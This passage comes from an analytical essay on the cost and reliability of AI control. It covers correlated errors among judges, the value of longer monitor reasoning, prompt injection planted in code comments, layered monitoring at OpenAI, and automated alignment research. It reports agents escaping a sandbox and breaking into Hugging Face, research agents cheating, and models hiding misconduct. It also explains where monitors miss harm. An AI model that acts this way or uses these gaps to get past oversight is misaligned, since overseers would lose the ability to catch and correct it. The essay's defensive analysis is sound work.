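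The vote worked on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. The limit rose on 86% of the questions, on average from 57% to 64%. The gain in success grew with the number of samples, from 1.2 points with 4 samples to 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64.

Neither the subject matter nor average error rates could have shown in advance which of the two would do better. When Iyengar predicted the GPQA gain from the judges' average rates, he got 10.0 points for 64 samples, about twice the real figure. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, and an average hides that. When he used the judges' record on each question instead, his prediction was within 0.2 points of the real gain. To find out whether a larger panel is worth paying for, a defender has to test it on labelled cases of the same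 kind of work.

These results don't carry over directly to control. In one of Iyengar's invented examples, a vote raises the acceptance rate for right answers from 60% to 100% and for wrong answers from 47% to 60%. The limit on success rises from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers are accepted. That is a good trade for someone solving science questions. But an operator who counts the harmful changes that pass would have to make the check stricter, giving up some of the reduction in false alarms, before calling the vote an improvement.

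The bank can also drop the majority rule and give every judge a veto, like the three checkers in the earlier example. Adding a judge then can't let more harm through, but nine independent judges with 93.1% accuracy per call would reject 47% of the right answers on MATH-500. Judges that tend to agree would reject fewer right answers, but they would also catch less harm, because they would tend to miss the same cases.

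Verifiers' scores can be combined in ways that do better than a simple vote, even without knowing which answers are right. An established method estimates each verifier's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them, assuming their errors are independent. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that this method did worse than a plain ensemble of the verifiers in 7 of 10 settings. Their own method first adjusts the verifiers' scores to make them less dependent on each other, and it beat both the plain ensemble and majority voting in every setting they charted except one, a set of olympiad problems. It still needs more than half of the verifiers to do better than chance on the question at hand. This condition fails in the cases a defender fears most, where an output has fooled the majority.

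### Judges that fail together

How often that happens depends on how alike the judges are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random picking among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

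Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are tempting to everybody. A more worrying result is that the more accurate two models were, the more of their mistakes they shared, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, a one standard deviation increase in the accuracy of one model in a pair went with 5.5 points more agreement on mistakes, while coming from the same company went with only 2.2 points more. Among the 349, company and underlying architecture mattered more. Buying a monitor from a competitor therefore helps somewhat, but it may help less as everyone's models improve.

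Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach the same conclusion with a different measure, which subtracts the overlap that two models' accuracies would produce by chance. All nine judges in their study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

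Kim and colleagues also find a bias in judges that grade by their own answers. Such a judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them, and underrates stronger ones, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are wrong. In control, the checker is usually weaker than the model it checks, so when that model works honestly, many of the checker's errors should be false alarms about things it doesn't understand. Those false alarms use up the audit budget.

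*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a defender could avoid these problems by using a different kind of checker. A *decision model* gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, whereas a language-model judge reasons before it answers. The study compared two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with three current language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It used 5,003 judgements, on material such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, for which human verdicts existed. The main runs took place in September 2026.

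The language-model judges mostly repeated the mistakes that the decision models had been most sure of. They repeated Jev's in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Using each company's more expensive model hardly changed the result for Jev, nor did letting the judges reason for longer. Pooling the verdicts of several judges was never significantly better than using the best one alone.

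Some of these may not be blind spots. On the panels with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes, so the models may have held a defensible minority opinion. Shared training material could also contribute, since the code released for training Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. Still, the models make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent, and they are far newer than the models in the two 2025 papers.

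This finding counts against using cascades of monitors to improve accuracy. The first monitor in a cascade keeps the verdicts it is sure of and passes on the rest, but other judges were most likely to share Jev's mistakes when Jev was sure. Passing on those verdicts too would seldom have helped, because the next judge would have made the same mistake. Even with the threshold chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, so cascades save money but add little accuracy. None of these studies covers OpenAI's activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity and differ more from a language-model judge than Jev does.

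### What comparing samples can reveal

A defender can incriminate a model without judging each sample. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a factual question and makes up an answer, it will often give a different one next time. To detect such arbitrary errors, the defender can ask the question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and distrust the model on that question if the answers form many small groups.

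Agreement among samples is much weaker evidence. Iyengar reports that on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the right answer at least once for 98% of the problems if one draws enough samples. Yet its most common answer is right for only about 43%, and drawing more samples doesn't change that, because it only makes clearer which answer is most common.

The same limit applies to a suspicious change in code. Let h be the probability that any one sample of a step is harmful. Ten samples contain at least one harmful and one harmless version with probability 1 − h^10 − (1 − h)^10. This is 99.8% when h is 50%, 65% when h is 10%, about 10% when h is 1%, and zero when h is 100%. Comparing samples is therefore a good way to catch a model that misbehaves on only some tries, but it can't catch one that does the same harmful thing every time.

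Even when the versions differ, someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Ten competent programmers would fix a payment bug in several ways, so a defender who treated every difference as a warning would get too many false alarms to handle. The comparison has to be limited to something narrow, like which files a change opens or where it sends data.

One way around consistent misbehaviour is to take some of the samples from another model. Evidence on honest errors again suggests that this would help little, because different models often fail on the same problems. On the MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and on 38 of the 128 problems both were right less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two would have gained about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it gained only 1.6. Larger models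 and larger groups of models also share failures. Of the 500 software-repair tasks in a well-known benchmark, 26 had not been solved by any of the 175 AI systems submitted.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

That last result may be too pessimistic when applied to control. Two models fail on the same mathematics problem because it is hard for both of them. But if the untrusted model deliberately hides a flaw in the payment software, a trusted model writing the same change has no reason to add that flaw, and comparing the two versions would reveal the difference.

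The main weakness of this evidence as a guide to control is that almost every figure describes models that were trying to get the answer right. This could make the figures too pessimistic about control in some ways and too optimistic in others. A judge more or less has to know the mathematics to see that a proof is wrong, so it shares its mistakes with any model that has learned the same things, but it may only have to read carefully to see that a change sends money to an unknown account. None of these papers shows that judges which share wrong beliefs about chemistry or algebra also miss the same sabotage. The 96% from Rao and Callison-Burch therefore can't simply replace the invented figure of one half for the checkers' shared misses.

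However, honest mistakes pass or fail a check by luck, while a model that wanted a harmful change to go through would have some choice about what to submit. The false acceptance rate that a developer measures on honest mistakes is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Iyengar's formula also assumes that the samples for a task are independent. He notes that even near-duplicate answers would violate this assumption, and a model with a settled aim would violate it far more.

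Iyengar advises remeasuring the verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes, and not assuming that a majority of judges converges on the truth. In AI control, remeasuring means repeating the test team's attacks. To be 95% confident that fewer than one harmful change in a thousand gets through, a developer needs to catch every one of about 3,000 independent attempts. If those attempts are variations on thirty ideas, the effective sample size is closer to thirty.

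## What more monitoring compute buys and costs

A bank that wants its monitor to make fewer errors can give it more computing power instead of adding more judges. The monitor can use that power to reason longer about each change to the payment software or to read changes that nobody was checking. Both uses draw on the same budget, and neither makes up for a lack of the other. Longer reasoning catches nothing in changes the monitor never reads, and the monitor can still misunderstand a change after reasoning about it at length.

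### Longer reasoning on each check

The closest evidence on longer reasoning comes from research on *adversarial robustness*, which is how well a model keeps doing its task when someone tampers with its input. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason before they answer. In the simplest tasks, a model received an arithmetic problem and a marked passage it was told to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. The researchers varied the attacker's effort and the length of the model's reasoning, and measured how often the attack worked. They did not train the models against the attacks.

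On many tasks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. This was unusual, because training larger models had done little to improve robustness. Longer reasoning also tends to improve a model's ordinary work, which the usual defences often make worse. A monitor that reasons longer might therefore reduce both false acceptances and false alarms at once.

The main exception was requests for help with wrongdoing. Attackers often found wordings for which a helpful answer did not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning did not stop them. Human graders also had trouble with these cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge applying a law someone else wrote. More time to think makes the judge more reliable, but it doesn't make a vague law clearer. The model also has to know the rules and distinguish its instructions from the material it is reading,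 and the study offers no evidence that longer reasoning helps with either.

Some of the attacks tried to make the model reason less, so a defender has good reason to set a minimum amount of reasoning for each check instead of letting the monitor decide how much to do.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise with 12 small open models. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting a model off at the limit and asking for its answer, or adding the word "Wait" if it stopped early. QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret key rose from around 60% to 80%. The extra tokens again made no clear difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused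 about 70% of them at every length.

These gains take a lot of compute. Raising QwQ's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, a factor of 160, cut its failures on planted instructions from 65% to 25%, a factor of 2.6. The remaining failure rate is 250 times the one-in-a-thousand standard from the bank example. If failures kept falling at the same rate, meeting that standard would take more than a trillion times as many tokens again. That figure is only illustrative, since QwQ is a small model and the OpenAI models came close to zero on some tasks, but it suggests how little a defender can rely on longer reasoning alone.

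When Wu and colleagues looked for the attacker's content in the reasoning as well as the final answer, the trend reversed. In the planted-instruction test, about 90% of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was clean with 100 tokens, but less than 20% was with 16,000. This happens because each additional token is another chance to give something away. If every token has at least a probability p of doing so, the probability for L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p were one in 10,000, for example, that would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The models' final answers had not become less robust, but the longer reasoning exposed more to anyone who could read it. Wu and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants.

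A monitor should keep its reasoning where the untrusted model can't read it. That may not be enough if the monitor uses tools while it reasons, because a bad step can then take effect before the monitor gives a final answer. OpenAI's automated investigators write and run code, but in an isolated environment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

More reasoning helps less against attacks on images. When a version of o1 with vision classified deliberately distorted photographs, the attacks worked 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this with the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that extra compute helps more when the attacked material resembles what the model saw in training. If so, a model that hasn't learned to interpret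 distorted images gains little from reasoning about them for longer.

Researchers compared three related vision models: one with no training on distorted images, one with some, and one with a great deal. They told each model to ignore any text in a picture, while an attacker adjusted the picture step by step to force a particular reply. The attack beat the first model despite the instruction, and by the end the instruction had made almost no difference to the second. It helped the third a lot, raising the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. A higher loss means the model is less likely to give the reply the attacker wants.

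Longer reasoning followed the same pattern. A newer model with 20 billion parameters gained little from it until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. In one example, both versions received a distorted photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original mentioned it four times, concluded there wasn't one, and misidentified the animal.

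### From resisting attacks to judging work

In all three studies the model was defending its own answer, which is only part of a monitor's job. The untrusted model writes what the monitor reads, so it can put instructions to the monitor in a code comment. The studies' results apply almost directly to that kind of attack, and they favour longer reasoning. But to catch a hidden flaw in the payment software, the monitor has to notice that the code is wrong, not resist an instruction. That is closer to the grading tasks in the study of decision models, where longer reasoning hardly changed how often the judges repeated Jev's confident mistakes.

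The problem with ambiguous requests probably does apply to monitoring too. "Is this change suspicious?" is as vague as most rules about misuse, but "Does this change send money to an account that the work order doesn't name?" has a definite answer, and a monitor can use extra tokens to trace where the money goes. A bank can therefore make better use of its monitoring compute by writing more specific rules. Writing them takes staff time, and they will cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of.

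By analogy with the weevil, extra reasoning may help a monitor least when it doesn't understand the code. If so, the extra compute would do less as the capability gap grows, which is when defenders need it most. I would not put much weight on this version of the analogy, though, because McDonald and colleagues found that their results depended on training on attacked material and were not explained by model size. Their finding suggests that a developer should train its monitor on examples of sabotage before giving it more compute for reasoning, although an untrusted model may do something unlike any of the examples.

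A developer can also use the compute to run a larger monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on OpenAI's monitoring, says OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors using GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, two other models of the same generation. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from tuning the monitoring prompt for Sol, and it published no detection rates. The comparison therefore supports using a better monitor, but it doesn't show how much the extra compute improves detection.

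None of this evidence includes false-acceptance rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. A monitor that reasons longer may rate everything as more suspicious. A test of longer reasoning would have to reset the pass mark at each length to keep the false-alarm rate fixed, as Iyengar did for his two Llama models.

### Reading more of the work

Extra reasoning by monitors would not have helped in the July incident. Diario TI reports that it began during internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The company had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and its main training runs. In August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for models at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools.

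A monitor can't catch harmful changes it doesn't read, so coverage limits how much any other improvement can help. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful changes it reads lets 10% through if it reads every change and 55% if it reads a random half. Even a perfect monitor would miss half of them at that coverage. To let through no more than one in a thousand, a monitor has to read at least 99.9% of the harmful changes. Nobody knows in advance which those are, so it has to read nearly every change that could do harm. Tighter permissions can reduce the number of such changes. Until the monitor reads almost all of those that remain, most of the money spent on deeper reasoning would be better spent on reading more changes.

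A defender can still avoid reading everything in full. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system that expands the one from August. The first layer consists of activation probes, which are classifiers like those in the August system. They send what they flag to a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Cases that still look bad go to an investigating agent. For sensitive work, a last layer compares the monitored agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence.

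The probes may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, so OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. To illustrate the reduction in compute with invented numbers, suppose that reading all the traffic with the second layer would take 15% as much compute as the agent uses, and that the probes take almost none. Suppose also that harmful activity is rare, and that the probes flag 95% of it and 10% of everything else. The second layer then reads about 14.5% of the traffic, which takes about 2.2% of the agent's compute instead of 15%. If it catches 90% of the harm it reads, and its misses are independent of the probes' misses, the two layers together catch about 86% of the harm, compared with 90% if the second layer read everything.

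Saving 85% of the compute for a loss of four percentage points looks worthwhile, and the saved compute could allow reasoning almost seven times as long on the remaining cases. But the second layer can't catch anything the probes fail to pass on to it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer for its main training runs and its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. This uses more compute but gives that work a fuller check.

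The 5% random sample works well against misbehaviour spread over many steps, like that of the agents in July, but poorly against a single bad line of code. If an agent takes 60 harmful steps and the system samples each one independently, it picks up at least one of them 95% of the time. If one change to the payment software contains a flaw and the probes pass it, the sample picks it up only 5% of the time. Sampling also gives the developer an estimate of what the probes miss, which may be its main value.

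OpenAI tested the enlarged system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew the incident in detail, though, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the test. A live case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later.

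Fifteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day and a half, but it would be too slow for a bank, where an agent can send a payment in seconds. OpenAI's monitors run alongside training, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish. To stop the first harmful act, a developer has to make the agent wait for the monitor's verdict, so longer reasoning by the monitor delays the agent as well as using more compute. It would make sense for the bank to hold payments and changes to live code until the monitor has finished, and to check other actions afterwards.

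Running monitors alongside training also lets a developer keep their flags from affecting reward. OpenAI has seen models hide misconduct after losing reward for reasoning that revealed it, so it leaves a sample's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it. A developer that penalized flagged samples could spend more on monitoring and find less misconduct because its models had learned to hide it.

### What the 20% measures

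OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% is the only public figure for how much compute monitoring on this scale takes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, published in August, reports the number correctly. The 20% is a share of the inference compute that the company monitors, where *inference* means running a model rather than updating it. If monitored inference made up a quarter of all the company's computing, the overhead would be 5% of the total. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual proportion.

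The Next Web says the system covers all inference with Astra, while OpenAI requires it only for inference with tools. Both descriptions cover an agent that can run code or reach a network, but OpenAI's requirement would leave out a plain conversation. OpenAI also says the cost varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation, so a developer can't assume that 20% would be right for its own work.

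Monitoring overhead is a ratio, so if OpenAI doubles the amount of work it monitors, the overhead can stay at 20% while the total cost doubles. The 20% is an August estimate, and coverage has grown since then. According to Diario TI, it now includes all of the staff's Codex traffic and most work with models that the company ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The estimate may therefore not describe the system as of October.

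Both compute and false alarms limit monitoring. False alarms keep OpenAI from running its alerts around the clock for every kind of work, partly because a limited number of people are available to respond. More compute could help if the investigating agents settled more of the false alarms correctly. Without published detection and false alarm rates, nobody outside the company can work out how much an additional percentage point of overhead would improve monitoring.

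### The budget rule

Whether a given level of checking lasts depends on three growth factors:

change in checking per unit of work = (budget growth × price fall) / growth in work

Suppose the bank doubles its monitoring budget over a period in which its monitor becomes five times cheaper to run and its agents do twenty times as much work. The bank can now buy ten times as much checking, but it has twenty times as much work to check, so a monitor that used to read every change can read only half of them (2 × 5 / 20 = 0.5).

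| Invented case | Budget growth | Fall in price per check | Growth in work | Change in checking per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Budget grows fourfold | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Work grows only tenfold | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Each check uses twice as much reasoning | 2 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| New monitor at the old monitor's price | 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 |

OpenAI's 20% is a share of spending, though, and a share grows with the work. Spending on the agents grows by the growth in work divided by the fall in the agents' own price. If the monitoring budget keeps pace with that spending, the growth in work cancels out of the rule:

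change in checking at a constant share = fall in the monitor's price / fall in the agents' price

If both become five times cheaper, a constant share buys the same coverage however much the work grows. In the starting case, the bank's agents do twenty times the work at a fifth of the price, so the bank spends four times as much on them, but its monitoring budget has only doubled. If monitoring began at 20% of agent spending, it is now at 10%. That halves the bank's coverage even though the monitoring budget rose, which would be easy to miss in an annual report.

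Holding the share constant may get harder when computing power is scarce. In a June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. Their analysis is informal, and they warn that the two figures are hard to compare.

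Even if demand grows faster than supply, monitoring coverage holds as long as agents and monitors both grow with supply, because work that nobody has the capacity to run doesn't need a monitor. The danger is that one company's agents grow with demand, by taking capacity from other uses, while its monitors grow only with supply. If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply 3.5-fold, checking per unit of work falls to 35% of its old level after one year and 12% after two.

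Larger budgets alone would not close such a gap. Epoch AI projects that capital spending by the companies with the largest data centres will rise about 30%, from $770 billion this year to over $1 trillion in 2027. This spending is on equipment, so it is only a rough proxy for a monitoring budget. If a monitoring budget grew by 30%, the price of a check would have to fall by a factor of 7.7 in a year to cover ten times the work, or by a factor of 2.7 to cover three and a half times as much.

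Monitoring also loses a company more sales when compute is scarce. At an overhead of 20%, monitors use one sixth of the combined compute of monitors and monitored agents, and a company with customers waiting could sell that capacity. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that the cost of monitoring belongs to internal research and won't be passed on to customers, but the company does not expect to make a profit before 2030. The easiest way to save money would be to monitor less of the work or give the monitor less time to think, and neither change would be visible in the product.

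Falling prices save the bank money only if it keeps a monitor of the same ability. It can then pay less each year to have the monitor read everything, but the ceiling stops rising. If the bank instead replaces the monitor each year with a better one at the old one's starting price, the ceiling keeps rising but the bank saves nothing, as in the last row of the table. OpenAI tuned its monitoring prompt for Sol, and its monitoring covers Astra, which scores 5 points higher than Sol on the Epoch index. Keeping the gap at that size means paying for a new monitor about as often as a new Astra comes out.

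## Whether trusted models improve fast enough

A developer that introduces a new monitor with each generation of models needs a reason to trust each monitor, either that it is weak or that there is good evidence about its aims.

### Two grounds for trust

If a developer trusts a checker because it is weak, that limits how capable the checker can be. A more capable model will probably know more about its own situation and reason better about strategy. At some point a model no longer counts as weak, and the developer needs another reason to trust it as a checker.

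Suppose that in the invented bank example this happens at 152 points. The trusted model, now at 150, reaches that score in two months and stays there. With a tolerated gap of 14 points, the ceiling stops rising at 166. The untrusted model starts at 158 and gains 15 points a year, so it reaches the ceiling in a little over six months instead of two years.

A developer might make a weak checker more useful by specialising it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Cisco's Antares models, which look for vulnerabilities in code. A model like that could become better at reading payment software without becoming much better at strategy. It is uncertain how long one ability could improve without the other, since recognising the cleverest flaws may take some strategic reasoning.

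If a developer trusts a checker because of evidence that its aims are good, the checker can be as strong as the worker, or stronger. But getting that evidence takes the kind of verification that control was meant to work without. A developer that could verify a strong checker's aims could probably verify the worker's aims the same way.

A checker needs less trust than a worker, so the problem is not completely circular. The bank's monitor reads and scores changes, so it doesn't need payment rights. If its aims are bad, it does harm mainly by passing harmful work, which a worker must first produce. The checker may also be last year's model, which people have had a year to test. The developer can therefore accept somewhat weaker evidence that a checker is trustworthy, unless the checker and the worker had similar training and have the same bad aims.

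Even so, the evidence has to be good enough to reveal serious problems, and recently it was not. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that one of the problems, biased reasoning, had decreased across its released models over time, and it suspects better training environments are the reason. So the models' behaviour may be improving even though developers are still poor at finding the worst behaviour before release.

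### Automating alignment research

Developers could trust stronger checkers sooner if research on models' aims sped up as much as research on their capabilities. AI models already help develop their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. Early results are encouraging. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that needs very little human work to reduce failures such as *sycophancy*, a model's habit of agreeing with the user's beliefs. According to Anthropic, other agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

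In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making up facts. For each failure, they chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

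The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half its gap to 100%. The evaluator combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on just one benchmark.

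In its summary, Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had not known about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in almost all the audits with Petri, a tool that uses one model to create scenarios and test another model over several turns of conversation. The improvement did not carry over in this way when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

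Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents found a better method for each of the seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

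Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure for each failure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The check for lost capability could also catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, and five of them lowered scores by 9.5 to 12 points. This would be a serious loss for a monitor, because its developer controls it mostly through written instructions.

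In the experiment most relevant to control, a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 (156 on the Epoch index) wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (158) that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

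The two models were only 2 points apart, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a single score, so the experiment provides little evidence about a gap of 8 or 14 points. Petri was an independent check in the tests on small models, but here it was the score being optimized, and the 65% is the best of 50 attempts to raise it. However, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made Opus more likely to notice it was being tested, which removes one way to get a misleadingly good score.

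Training a model against an audit makes the audit less useful as evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims. A model with good aims passes the audit 95% of the time, and one with dangerous aims passes 50% of the time. A pass lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to 5.5%. If training against the audit has taught models with dangerous aims to pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.5%. The training may also have improved the model's aims, but the pass can't show whether it did.

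A smaller result suggests this is a practical problem. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that had to propose unusual methods, and both did at least as well as the ordinary agents on the benchmarks they were optimising. In the independent audit, the unusual method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The agents doing this research are untrusted models. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, though some agents tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these 39 attempts. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus still tends to reveal bad intentions in its written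 reasoning. Anthropic warns that later models may not do this as reliably, a concern Pachocki at OpenAI shares.

These results show that agents can quickly and cheaply fix failures that people already know how to measure. That should make models better behaved. But trusted models improve only as fast as developers gain justified confidence in them, which also depends on finding failures that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on finding those failures. Their agents could test a method in 30 minutes, whereas some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

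### How far behind the available models are

Capability is easier to track than trust, so the closest measured substitute for a trend in trusted models is the capability gap between the best *open-weight models* and the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so the bank could run one as a checker on its own computers, without depending on the company that sold it the worker. The gap shows how strong a checker the bank could get this way, relative to the best closed models.

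In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models were on average three months, or about 7 index points, behind the best models. From January to May 2026, it measured an average lag of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 11 points.

The two 2026 figures don't seem to match because the time lag comes from a lenient test. At 14 points a year, the best score would take almost seven months to rise by 8 points. But Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

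The lag is longer in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's cyber score combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write code that exploits a security weakness. A monitor for payment software needs a related skill, so the cyber lag may be a better guide for the bank than the general lag.

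Government testers have found similar gaps. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put the previous Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at these tasks than the strongest closed American models.

All these figures measure the supply of nearly leading models, not of trusted ones. An open model a few months behind the leaders meets neither ground for trust by default. It isn't obviously weak. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5. Researchers can study an open model's internal activity, but having its parameters doesn't reveal its aims.

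Either kind of progress can happen without the other. If open models caught up with closed ones, the bank would have stronger models to choose from but no more reason to trust them. If a company found convincing evidence that its own model from last year had good aims, it would have a much better checker, but the lag that Epoch AI measures wouldn't change. To measure progress in trusted models, a developer would have to record, with each new release, the score of the best model it accepts as a checker and its reasons for accepting that model.

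The lag also understates the distance to the strongest models. Epoch AI can rank only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies don't always release their best ones. If a company has an unreleased model 5 points ahead of its best public one, a checker 8 points behind the public model is 13 points behind the unreleased one. That is just under the 14-point gap tolerated in the bank example. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones.

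Still, the gap was nearly constant, changing from 7 points to 8, with a range of 7 to 11. If trusted models could stay that close to the leaders, and the tolerated gap also stayed the same, the formula for the time left would give no crossing date.

### Two ratings for every model

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, introduced earlier for its success rates, gives a way to think about whether the tolerated gap does stay the same. Its four authors, from MIT, had language models play games in which one model tries to get past oversight and another tries to stop it. They gave each model two Elo ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as the model being overseen. The ratings determine how often the overseer should win:

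overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better, which they used as a measure of general capability. They expected three stages. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line as general capability increases. Eventually the rating levels off again because extra capability no longer helps, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The researchers found this pattern in a simple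 counting game in which programs written by the models played each other.

On the upper plateau, replacing an overseer with a more capable model brings no benefit. If the overseen model reaches its own upper plateau first, the overseer can keep improving relative to it. Between the plateaus, the trend depends on the two slopes, meaning how many points each model's game rating gains per point of general capability.

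The slopes differed widely across the four main games:

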